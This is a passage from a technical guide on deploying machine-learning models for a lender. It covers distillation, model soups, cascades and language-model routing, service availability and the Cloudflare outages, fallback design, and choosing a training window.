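The lender chose an EBM because the ensemble of boosted trees and a neural network would have prevented too few defaults to cover its costs, including the cost of running it. A lender can often cut running costs while keeping much of the ensemble's accuracy by training one small model to imitate the ensemble, merging several networks into one, or calling the expensive model only for difficult cases.

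### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger model or an ensemble (the teacher). *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2006 paper in which Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compressed ensembles of thousands of simple models into a single shallow network that did at least as well. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its usual form in 2015.

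A student can learn more from the teacher's probabilities than from the original labels. Two borrowers who both repaid have the same label, but the teacher may put their risks at 2% and 15%. These probabilities are called soft targets. When there are more than two classes, they also show which classes resemble each other. Suppose an ensemble sorts uploaded documents into payslips, pension statements and utility bills, and gives one document raw scores of 6, 4 and 0. The softmax function turns raw scores z into probabilities:

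pⱼ(τ) = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(zₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how soft the targets are. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At 4, they are 55%, 33% and 12%, so the student gets a clearer signal about the less likely classes.

The student then minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = α × [−Σ yⱼ log pⱼ(1)] + (1 − α) × τ² × [−Σ qⱼ(τ) log pⱼ(τ)]

Here y is the true label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), and p and q are the probabilities given by the student and the teacher. The first bracket is the ordinary training loss, and the second grows as the student's probabilities differ more from the teacher's. The weight α balances the two, and the factor τ² keeps the second from shrinking at high temperatures.

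To distil its pair, the lender would run it over past applications, store the estimated risks and train the student to reproduce them. With α at zero, training the student doesn't require loan outcomes, so the lender can include recent loans and refused applicants. These new cases are useful because, as Stanton and colleagues found, students matched their teacher better and were better calibrated when trained on data not used to train the teacher. Students were more accurate when trained on the teacher's own training data, and using both kinds of data combined these advantages.

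### How closely a student matches its teacher

Stanton and colleagues distilled an ensemble of five image-recognition networks into a single "student" network of the same design, using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With a standard recipe, the student and the ensemble chose the same class for 84.5% of test pictures. The best of many variations on the recipe reached only 86%. Students of a completely different ensemble often agreed with the first ensemble almost as much, which suggests that much of the agreement came from both models being right.

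A network failed to copy even a teacher of identical design, so the student's size was not the main problem. In one such test, the two agreed on 79% of the training pictures after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% only when the student's initial weights were more than a third of the way from random values to the teacher's. A perfect solution existed, but ordinary training did not find it from a random start. On an easy task with handwritten digits, however, agreement exceeded 99%.

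Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, also found that student and teacher never agreed 100% of the time. Their main result is that distillation helps most when the student has much less data than its teacher. With a tenth of the teacher's data from CIFAR-100, a student trained on labels was 35% accurate, and distillation added 25 percentage points. With all the data, the label-trained student reached 74%, and distillation added only 2 points. A lender that trains teacher and student on the same loans should expect a gain closer to 2 points than to 25. Running the teacher also takes computing time. For two of the three teachers they tried with a small language model, distillation needed more computation than training on labels to reach the same quality.

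Soft targets pass on something specific to the teacher. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compared students trained on the soft targets of two networks that differed only in their random seed. Each student's scores were slightly closer to its own teacher's than to the other teacher's. When a student was trained only on a teacher's final decisions, its scores were no closer to that teacher's than to the other's.

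A student distilled from an ensemble may lose the ensemble's good calibration. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that a student can rank the classes as its teacher does and still be poorly calibrated. Exact imitation would copy the teacher's calibration too, but students imitate imperfectly. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the student that matched its teacher most closely was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

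Calibrating the ensemble before distilling it therefore makes sense. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which used 17 teachers, found a strong correlation between the teacher's calibration error and the student's accuracy. In *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026), students of calibrated teachers had lower calibration error when the data shifted. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) used mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, to distill an accurate but overconfident network into a student that was better calibrated than its teacher and similarly accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the transfer of calibration to smaller students is largely untested for language models that act as agents over many steps.

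*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) found that student language models fell much further behind their teachers under distribution shift than on familiar data. One reason is that standard distillation gives every example equal weight, including those on which the teacher relies on a coincidence in the data. A lender's student model could match the ensemble on last year's loans but do noticeably worse than the ensemble in a recession.

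Distillation also lets people use a tabular foundation model with less computation. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced a program that distils the model into a small neural network or a tree ensemble for one dataset. The developers reported accuracy competitive with tuned boosted trees on their own collection of datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), distilled versions of the newer model make predictions in under a millisecond on an ordinary processor and keep most of its accuracy.

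The student's AUC can be similar to the ensemble's even if distillation has failed. Before release, the lender should also count how often the two models make different decisions, compare their calibration, and repeat both checks on the most recent loans and on each important group of applicants.

### Distilling an ensemble into one tree

If the student is a small decision tree, people can read it. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to build a single tree that makes exactly the same decision as a random forest for every possible input.

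The thresholds in the forest's trees divide the space of possible applicants into boxes, and the forest makes the same decision everywhere inside a box. Three thresholds on each of 17 features produce 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, boxes. The algorithm looks for the smallest tree that separates boxes with different decisions. It tries a split, solves the problem for the region on each side, and stores the results so that it never solves the same region twice. Finding this tree is NP-hard, and so is checking that a finished tree matches the forest.

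Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves. In the table, the exact tree is the one with the smallest depth, and the numbers are averages over ten test folds.

| Dataset | Leaves in forest | Leaves in exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of forest | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 16 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
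| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 0.746 | 0.750 |

A tree that copies a forest exactly can still be too large to read. The one for breast cancer has 2,279 leaves, most of which cover combinations of features that no patient in the training data had. Pruning removes every split that has training examples on only one side. The pruned tree is much smaller, but it is no longer guaranteed to make the same decision as the forest in unusual cases.

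The method took a fraction of a second on the FICO data, but the forest there had only ten shallow trees, while a typical boosted model has hundreds, and the time grows exponentially with the number of features. The method also copies only the forest's vote, not its estimated risks.

Larger ensembles usually have to be approximated by a single tree, which can be much less accurate. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), an ordinary single tree predicting household income from survey answers explained 28% of the variation in new data, while 500 boosted trees explained 55%. Using several representative trees is a compromise. Kronziel and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, found that adding trees generally made the substitute match the forest more closely and predict more accurately. But each added tree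 makes the result harder to read.

### Whether the small model still explains the original

A lender could keep the ensemble for its decisions and use the distilled tree only to explain them. The usual condition, described in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), is that the simple model must be highly similar to the original.

Even if the tree agrees with the ensemble on most decisions, it may not explain enough of the ensemble's refusals. Suppose each refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants and they agree on 95% of all decisions. They disagree on 500 applicants, and since they refuse equal numbers, the tree approves 250 of the people whom the ensemble refuses. The tree therefore provides no reason for a quarter of the ensemble's refusals.

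The lender can detect these cases by running both models, but the models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. If the tree is accurate enough, it is safer to let it make the decisions. The path through the tree then explains each decision exactly, and the ensemble is used only to train the tree.

### Averaging the weights of several networks

An ensemble of k neural networks averages their outputs, so it has to run all k. A model soup averages their weights instead and runs the single network that results:

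ensemble: (1/k) Σ f(x, θᵢ)

soup: f(x, (1/k) Σ θᵢ)

Here f(x, θᵢ) is the output of a network with weights θᵢ for input x. The soup needs the same resources to run as one network, however many networks went into it.

Averaging the weights of two networks can destroy what they have learned. Suppose networks A and B each have two internal units. In network A, unit 1 measures debts, unit 2 measures missed payments, and the risk score is 3 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so its score is 1 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2. The two networks always give the same score. After averaging, both units measure half of debts plus half of missed payments, and both have a weight of 2. The score is now 2 × debts + 2 × missed payments, although both original networks gave debts three times as much weight as missed payments.

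Networks that start from the same trained model tend to avoid this problem because their units already have settled roles. Fine-tuning takes a network trained on a large general dataset and continues its training on a specific task. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) explains that networks fine-tuned from the same model often end up in the same region of low error, so a network with weights between theirs also has low error. Starting from the same random weights is not enough. In an experiment the paper cites, two networks began with identical random weights but saw the ImageNet photographs in a different order, and averaging their weights gave a network that did no better than chance. When the two shared an early part of their training, averaging no longer reduced accuracy.

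The team's preferred recipe, the greedy soup, starts with the fine-tuned network that does best on validation data. It then goes through the others from best to worst, keeping each one only if adding it to the average doesn't lower validation accuracy. For the results in the table, the team fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. The shifted test sets contain harder or unusual images, such as sketches.

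| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets | Networks to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.4% | 47.8% | 1 |
| Soup of all networks | 80.0% | 51.5% | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% | 1 |
| Ensemble of all networks | 81.2% | 50.8% | 72 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% | several |

The greedy soup improved accuracy on ImageNet by less than half as much as the greedy ensemble, but it was more accurate than the ensemble on the shifted images. The soup of all 72 networks was less accurate on ImageNet than the best single network. Networks fine-tuned with a high learning rate can move too far from the others to average well, and the greedy recipe leaves them out. Gains were smaller on text, and two of the eight text tests showed no gain.

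Unlike ensembles, soups don't improve calibration, so a lender that uses the predicted probabilities still has to check them. The lender also can't make a soup from its boosted trees and neural network, because they have no matching weights to average. It could make one from several fine-tuned versions of a model that reads payslips, with little extra computation if it has already trained them while tuning hyperparameters. Averaging the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original is a related way to protect the original's abilities.

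### Sharing weights within one network

Other methods build the ensemble into a single network from the start. TabM, which did well in TabArena, imitates 32 simple neural networks that share most of their weights. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, replace the usual layer, which computes Wx + b, with a version that differs slightly for each member i:

lᵢ(x) = sᵢ ⊙ (W(rᵢ ⊙ x)) + bᵢ

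The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. All members share the large table of weights W, and each has its own short lists rᵢ, sᵢ and bᵢ. If a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W contains 262,144 numbers and each member adds 1,536. A layer for 32 members has about 311,000 numbers, compared with 8.4 million for 32 separate layers. Across 46 datasets, tuned TabM models had 1.4 million parameters on average, and ordinary networks of the same basic type had 1.0 million.

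The members of a TabM model train at the same time, and training stops when their average prediction is best. Individual members are weak, and even the best was no better than an ordinary network, but their average was much more accurate. Sharing weights also gave better results than training 32 separate networks together, probably because it limits overfitting. Too many members can reduce accuracy, though wider or deeper networks can use more of them before this happens.

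Erickson and colleagues' TabArena results show how much this saves. These are tuned ratings and prediction times:

| Model | Elo | Seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (TorchMLP) | 1223 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary networks with different settings, ensembled | 1334 | 1.95 |
| TabM | 1455 | 0.17 |

TabM has a higher rating than the ensemble of ordinary networks and takes less than a tenth of the time. The comparison is rough because TabM ran on a GPU and processed numerical features more elaborately.

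TabM's extra computing time is mostly in training. On a weather dataset with 13 million rows, an optimised version took 1.3 hours to train, compared with 15 minutes for an ordinary network and 10 minutes for XGBoost, but it had the lowest error of the three. TabM also kept its lead over other neural networks on nine datasets with realistic splits, such as training on earlier data and testing on later data. Gorishniy and colleagues did not test whether disagreement among TabM's members is a good warning of unfamiliar inputs, so a lender would need to test this before relying on it.

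### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap model first and calls a more expensive one only when the cheap model seems unsure. Let c be the cost of the cheap model, C the cost of the large one and p the share of cases that go on to it. Every one of N cases costs c, and pN of them cost a further C. Dividing the total by N gives

expected cost = c + p × C

This is less than the cost of always using the large model if p is below 1 − c/C.

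Suppose the lender uses language models to check 10,000 payslips. The small model costs $0.002 per payslip and is right 90% of the time. The large one costs $0.05 and is right 96% of the time. This cost ratio of 1:25 is within the range of 1:13.75 to 1:100 tested in *SATER* (2025), a study of routing and cascades. If the cascade sends 2,000 payslips on to the large model, the average cost per payslip is $0.002 + 0.2 × $0.05 = $0.012.

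Accuracy depends on which 2,000 payslips the cascade sends to the large model. The small model makes 1,000 errors in total. If its confidence score is informative, 800 of these might be among the payslips sent on. The large model might then get 200 of the 2,000 wrong, since they are harder than average. If the score is useless, the cascade in effect picks payslips at random.

| Method | Errors among 8,000 kept | Errors among 2,000 escalated | Accuracy | Total cost |
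|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | – | – | 90.0% | $20 |
| Large model only | – | – | 96.0% | $500 |
| Cascade, informative confidence | 200 | 200 | 96.0% | $120 |
| Cascade, useless confidence | 800 | 80 | 91.2% | $120 |

Cascades reduce average waiting time more than the longest waits. If the lender's boosted trees take 20 milliseconds and the neural network adds 60 for a tenth of applicants, the average wait is 26 milliseconds. Those applicants still wait 80 milliseconds, so the 99th percentile is the same as if every applicant went through both models.

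A cascade can also keep most decisions interpretable. The lender could use its EBM for clear cases and use the pair only when the estimated risk is close to 8%. But then the applicants nearest the threshold, who might have the most reason to question a refusal, would get the decisions hardest to explain.

### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score that is too high by the same amount for every case does little harm, because the lender can raise the threshold for escalation. The more serious problem is a score that is too high for some kinds of case and too low for others. Suppose the cascade keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 90%:

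| Payslips | Stated confidence | Actually correct | What the cascade does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 95% | 70% | Keeps the answer |
| Photographed | 85% | 97% | Calls the large model |

The cascade keeps the small model's answers on handwritten payslips, 30% of which are wrong, and escalates photographs that the small model almost always reads correctly. No single threshold can fix this, because any threshold that escalates the handwritten payslips also escalates the photographs. The lender has to recalibrate the confidence score separately for each kind of payslip, or train a better score. A distilled student needs the same check before it becomes the first stage, since it may not have its teacher's calibration.

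The lender can't detect this fault from the cascade's cost, but it can send a small random sample of the cases the small model kept to the large model and examine the disagreements. This misses errors that both models make, which Kim and colleagues found to be common among language models, so people should check some cases too. The lender should also track the share of cases that the cascade escalates. If worse scans raise that share from 20% to 60%, the cost of processing 10,000 payslips rises from $120 to $320.

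### Routing between language models

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. If the router costs almost nothing to run, the expected cost per question is (1 − p) × c + p × C, where c and C are the costs of running the small and large models and p is the share of questions sent to the large one. This is p × c less than for a cascade with the same p, which runs the small model on every question. But the router has to estimate how hard a question is from the question alone.

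*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, collects results from many such systems. MixLLM reached 97% of GPT-4's quality at 24% of its cost, and BEST-Route cut costs by 60% with a 1.6% loss of quality. With HybridLLM, the loss of quality grew faster than the savings as the small model took on more work. For one pair of models, sending 20% of the questions to the small one reduced quality by at most 1%, but sending 40% reduced it by about 4%. With a weaker small model, the loss at 40% was as high as 10%. The studies measured quality in different ways and used different sets of models, so their results don't show which router is best. Many of the models are also old, and the savings depend on current prices.

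Savings can be smaller when the user wants to keep the larger model's full accuracy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained a simple predictor to estimate a small model's chance of success from its internal activity before it starts to answer. Questions with an estimate below 60% went to a larger model. On mathematics problems, this matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

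A system can also decide when to escalate without a confidence estimate. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the choice of model directly, so it doesn't need a separate prediction of each answer's quality, which might be miscalibrated. It balanced quality and cost well on ten benchmarks and could use new models without retraining. However, the router can still choose badly on kinds of question that were rare in its training.

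### The methods compared

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per prediction | Interpretability | Points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Usually the highest on familiar data | All members | Usually poor | Any member can delay or stop the answer |
| Distilled model | Often close to the ensemble, but can fall behind on shifted data | One small model | Depends on the student, which explains only its own decisions | Lost calibration; different decisions for some groups |
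| Exact born-again tree | Same as the forest | One tree | Good if the tree is small | Too slow to build for many features; pruning can change unusual cases |
| Model soup | Often above the best single network | One network | Same as one network | Needs a shared trained starting point; little gain in calibration |
| TabM | Above an ensemble of ordinary networks in TabArena | Slightly more than one network | Same as one network | Members share weights, so one fault can affect them all |
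| Cascade | Close to the large model if confidence is informative | c + p × C | Depends on which model decides | Misleading confidence; rising escalation; hard cases need both models running |

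## Keeping the service running when a part fails

Ensembles, cascades and protective checks all add parts to a service, and any of these parts can fail or respond slowly. An extra part makes the service more reliable if it can take over from another, but less reliable if every request depends on it.

### Availability when every part is needed

Suppose the lender's service calls ten components for each application, including the credit bureau, the bank-transaction feed, the feature store, an identity check and the EBM. Each is available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. If the lender needs all ten to reach a decision, its availability is

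0.999¹⁰ = 0.990

If either of two components can do the job, the service is down only when both are down, which happens 0.001² of the time.

| Arrangement | Share of time down | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| Ten components, all needed | 1.0% | 87 hours |
| Two components, either is enough | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| Three components, any two are enough | 0.0003% | 95 seconds |

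An ensemble's effect on availability depends on how it combines its models. A stack of twelve models that needs every prediction has an availability of 98.8%. If the stack can work with whichever predictions arrive, it keeps running as long as one model does.

### Waiting for the slowest part

Suppose the lender makes its ten calls in parallel and waits for all of them. Each call is slower than its own 99th percentile 1% of the time. The chance that none of the ten is slow is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so 9.6% of applications have at least one slow call. To cut that to 1%, each component would have to meet its deadline 99.9% of the time.

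*The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes how delays from slow servers grow in Google's systems, where one request can go to thousands of servers. If each server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second for one call in 100, a request that needs 100 servers will take over a second 63% of the time. In one real service, the 99th-percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for a single call and 140 milliseconds for all the calls in a request to finish. The 99th-percentile time for the fastest 95% of calls to finish was 70 milliseconds, so waiting for the slowest 5% accounted for half of the 99th-percentile time.

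One remedy is a hedged request. The caller sends a request to one server and, if no answer arrives within a short delay, sends a copy to another server that holds the same data. It uses whichever answer comes first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the copy after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2% more requests. Hedging fails when the same cause slows both servers. If the credit bureau is overloaded, a second request from the lender only lengthens the queue.

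Measuring each model separately can hide delays in a service that combines several. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports lessons from a year of running such services. The models' start-up delays compounded, although the team had expected the total to equal the delay of the slowest model. Figures for each model's speed and error rate did not reveal such problems, so the team had to time whole requests and break down the total by component.

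### Why parts fail together

The calculations above assume independent failures, but components often share a dependency that can fail. Two models may read the same feature store or depend on the same credit bureau, and two suppliers may rent machines in the same data centre.

Even a small shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose two interchangeable models are each down 0.1% of the time, and a fifth of that downtime comes from a data feed they share. Both are then down at least 0.02% of the time, or almost two hours a year, compared with 32 seconds a year if their failures were independent. Adding a third model that uses the same feed would barely help.

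Two models can also be wrong on the same cases while both are running, as Kim and colleagues found for language models. Before relying on a backup, the lender should list everything the main model and the backup each need, including passwords and network connections, and look for items on both lists.

### Entanglement and chains of corrections

Extra models also make a service harder to change safely. Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning systems accumulate more technical debt than ordinary software. Technical debt is the future cost of shortcuts taken to build something quickly. They attributed the difference to entanglement, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything": a change to any input or setting can alter how the model uses all the others.

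Improving one model in an ensemble can make the ensemble worse, which is another form of entanglement. If two models' errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of their average error is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.75. The lender then improves one model, reducing its standard deviation to 0.9, but its errors become more like the other model's, and the correlation increases to 0.8. The variance of the average error rises to (1 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.9)/4 = 0.81.

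A chain of corrections creates a similar problem. Suppose the lender's model puts students' risk 3 percentage points too high. Instead of retraining it, the team adds a small model that subtracts 3 points from its estimate for students. Later, another team adds a correction for students with a guarantor. When someone fixes the original model, a student whose true risk is 5% gets an estimate of 2%, because the old correction still applies. The lender now has to retrain and test the whole chain to make any improvement. Sculley and colleagues recommend training the original model to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model.

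The same thing can happen without the lender's knowledge if a supplier corrects a badly calibrated score. The team can prevent this by keeping a frozen copy of the old score until they have tested the new one, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain it.

Improving one model can make the models that depend on it perform worse, even after they are retrained. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a system in which one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images and others use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After the team retrained the detectors on the new version's output, the precision of one car detector still fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and that of a pedestrian detector from 34.4 to 27.6.

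The new distance model was better at close range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian result had a different cause, since the test counted only people within 20 metres. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When the team trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised precision from 30.5 to 34.2, which was still no better than the original combination. With a different pedestrian detector, the same training gave a clear improvement over the original.

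Later work suggests that these maintenance problems persist. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 kinds of technical debt, many of which stay hidden and spread through connected pipelines. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers, one of whom described merging models into fewer, larger ones to avoid faults between them. But *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) argues that a single large model is an extreme case of entanglement, because training shapes all its functions together.

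There is also some evidence that good engineering helps. *Scalable Inference Architectures* describes a service in which engineers could replace one model, keep the others fixed, and measure the effect on the whole service. None of these works shows how often entanglement causes trouble in running systems, so the lender should treat it as a known risk whose size is unclear.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

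Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person, and customers can block traffic based on the score. According to Cloudflare's (2025) report on the outage, a feature file lists the traits the model uses. Attackers change tactics quickly, so a database query produced a new file every five minutes, and the network copied it to all its machines.

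At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to make queries safer and more reliable. The query that built the feature file did not specify which database to read, so after the change it returned duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200. The duplicates put the file over that limit. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles web requests, could not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages.

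The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many real visitors.

The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database in stages. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and each file could be good or bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, as it might under attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. The first errors appeared at 11:28, but engineers did not stop the system from producing new files until 14:24. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, after they sent out an older file, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

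Several protective features made the outage worse. Software that adds detail to error reports used so much computing power that it slowed responses. The tool that keeps bots out of Cloudflare's login page depended on the failing network, so many customers could not log in to change their settings.

Refreshing the file every few minutes was a sensible defence against new bots, but it also spread the bad file everywhere before anyone could test it. Cloudflare already released software gradually, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing similar outages, acknowledges that the company had not done the same for configuration, which includes files like this one.

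A second outage followed on 5 December, before the changes were complete. It affected 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served and lasted about 25 minutes. While responding to a security flaw in other companies' software, engineers turned off an internal test with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. According to Cloudflare (2025), nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so exposed an old bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because operators facing unexpected behaviour need ways to change a running system.

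Even the repair programme caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task meant to replace a risky manual one. It should have removed only the internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle, but a faulty query selected all the others too. The task worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage. An engineer stopped it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those it could have affected.

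Cloudflare completed the programme later in 2026. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps the last good one. If it has no good file, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what teams decided in advance. The company also created emergency access routes for 18 key services and practised using them with more than 200 staff.

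Releasing updates gradually makes some customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, but Cloudflare judged that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. For some services, it updates free customers first, so they get new protection sooner but also encounter more faults.

### Choosing what happens when a part fails

The lender has to make similar choices for each component, starting with the timeout, which is how long it waits for a response before ending the call. If the credit bureau answers 99% of calls within 800 milliseconds and the lender stops waiting at that point, the lender will decide 1% of applications without a bureau record. A longer timeout preserves accuracy but keeps applicants waiting longer. Retrying failed calls can add to an overload, as when a backlog of logins and retries slowed Cloudflare's dashboard during its recovery. A circuit breaker prevents this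 by pausing all calls to a component after repeated failures.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents and tested several safeguards by deliberately causing faults. Circuit breakers reduced the spread of failures by 89%, and output-quality checks caught 73% of silent declines before they affected users. Systems with at least three of the safeguards recovered 71% faster. For a component that fails every 1,000 hours and normally takes an hour to repair, that would raise availability from 99.9% to 99.97%. The benefit to the lender would depend on whether its faults resemble those in the tests.

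Once a call has timed out, the service can answer with the models that did respond. Google's search systems sometimes do this, and Dean and Barroso explain that it does little harm because any one server has less than a one in 1,000 chance of holding the best result. Losing a model from a small ensemble matters much more. If the third model had timed out for the applicant with estimates of 7%, 7% and 30%, the average would have been 7% and the lender would have approved the loan instead of refusing it.

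Partial answers therefore need their own calibration and cut-off. Twelve models have 4,095 possible combinations, so the lender should approve a few in advance and use a simpler model in all other cases. The lender must also record which models contributed to each decision, or it can't explain the decision later.

The simpler model could be a scorecard that uses only the application form, so that it still works when the bureau is down. Several of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an old or simple model for emergencies, and one accepted that the backup would lose money while it ran.

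The lender can compare that loss with the cost of making applicants wait. In an invented example, it receives 100,000 applications a year and its main model is unavailable 1% of the time, so the scorecard handles 1,000 of them. If the scorecard led to ten more defaults at $4,000 each, the lender would lose $40,000, compared with $60,000 if it asked those applicants to return later and lost 200 good customers worth $300 each.

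Checking generated files and incoming data can prevent some failures. Before accepting a new file, the lender's software can check its size, look for duplicates and impossible values, and compare it with the previous version. But strict checks reject some good data. If each of 50 features has a check that gives a false alarm on 1% of days, at least one false alarm will occur on about 40% of days. Shankar and colleagues found that false alarms led engineers to ignore warnings, and could lower accuracy by triggering a switch from good predictions to those of a weaker backup. Checks also take time, though Bayram and Ahmed note that running them in parallel can limit the delay.

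Using the last good file for an hour barely reduces accuracy, but the loss grows as the file ages. The lender should set a maximum age for each file.

If no usable data or backup remains, the service must either fail open, continuing without the missing check, or fail closed, stopping or refusing the request. If the lender's payslip check fails open, honest applicants notice nothing, but anyone who can overload the check can get a loan with a forged payslip. If it fails closed, nobody gets a loan until the check recovers. The lender could approve small loans without the check and send larger applications to a person for review.

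The choice between failing open and failing closed should be explicit, because a default value can otherwise determine it by accident. Cloudflare's older proxy appeared to fail open, but it assigned a score of zero, which caused traffic to be blocked for customers who blocked bots. Similarly, if the lender's software records missing bureau data as zero missed payments, it will treat every affected applicant as a reliable borrower.

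### Removing parts on purpose

The lender can test these choices by breaking one component at a time. It should first replay past applications without the component's output, measure the changes in AUC and approval rate, and count the decisions that differ. It can then repeat the test on a copy of the service, and finally on a small share of live applications, with an error limit that stops the test automatically.

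| Design | What to break | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout and circuit breaker | Delay the bureau's answers by ten seconds | 99th percentile of waiting time; calls still going to the bureau |
| Partial answer | Stop one model, then each approved group of models | AUC, calibration and changed decisions |
| Fallback scorecard | Cut off the bureau and the feature store | Whether the scorecard still runs; extra defaults on past loans |
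| File checks | Supply a file that is empty, doubled in size or a week old | Whether the service keeps the last good file; false alarms on normal files |
| Failing open or closed | Stop the payslip check and remove its backup | Forged payslips accepted; honest applicants delayed |

Each test should cover slow and wrong answers as well as missing ones. Cloudflare's feature file arrived on time but was too large, so a test that only removed the file would have missed the fault. The safeguards need testing too, including every type of rule that a kill switch can disable. Before the February outage, Cloudflare had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow, but not what would happen when an automated task made changes on its own.

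Some components may not be worth keeping. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out one feature at a time to find those that add little. The lender has to retrain the model without the feature each time, because a model trained with it will usually do worse when it is missing. If removing all the bank-transaction features lowered the AUC by only 0.001, the lender could drop that feed and depend on nine components instead of ten, which would cut its expected downtime from 87 hours a year to 79.

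## Adapting to changing data without losing what worked

Even a well-chosen model in a reliable service goes out of date as applicants, prices and the economy change. The lender can retrain it on newer loans, but the new model will make some mistakes the old one did not.

### How much history to use

Suppose the lender wants to predict what share of next month's new borrowers will miss their first payment. It makes 400 loans a month, about 5% of borrowers miss that payment, and the prediction is the average of the last w months. Chance alone gives this average a standard error of

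√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400w)

If the true rate is rising by d percentage points a month, the average is also out of date. The months in the window are on average (w + 1)/2 months before the month being predicted, so the prediction is too low by d(w + 1)/2 percentage points. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared noise and the square of this shortfall.

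| Window | Stable rate | Rising by 0.1 a month | Rising by 0.3 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 3 months | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 6 months | 0.44 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 12 months | 0.31 | 0.72 | 1.98 |

A longer window reduces noise but includes more outdated data. Of these windows, 12 months is best if nothing changes, six if the rate rises slowly and three if it rises quickly, but the lender doesn't know in advance which will happen.

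Late outcomes increase this lag. The lender learns about a missed first payment within weeks but has to wait a year to see who defaults. If the default rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, that wait puts the estimate from any window a further 1.2 points behind the current rate.

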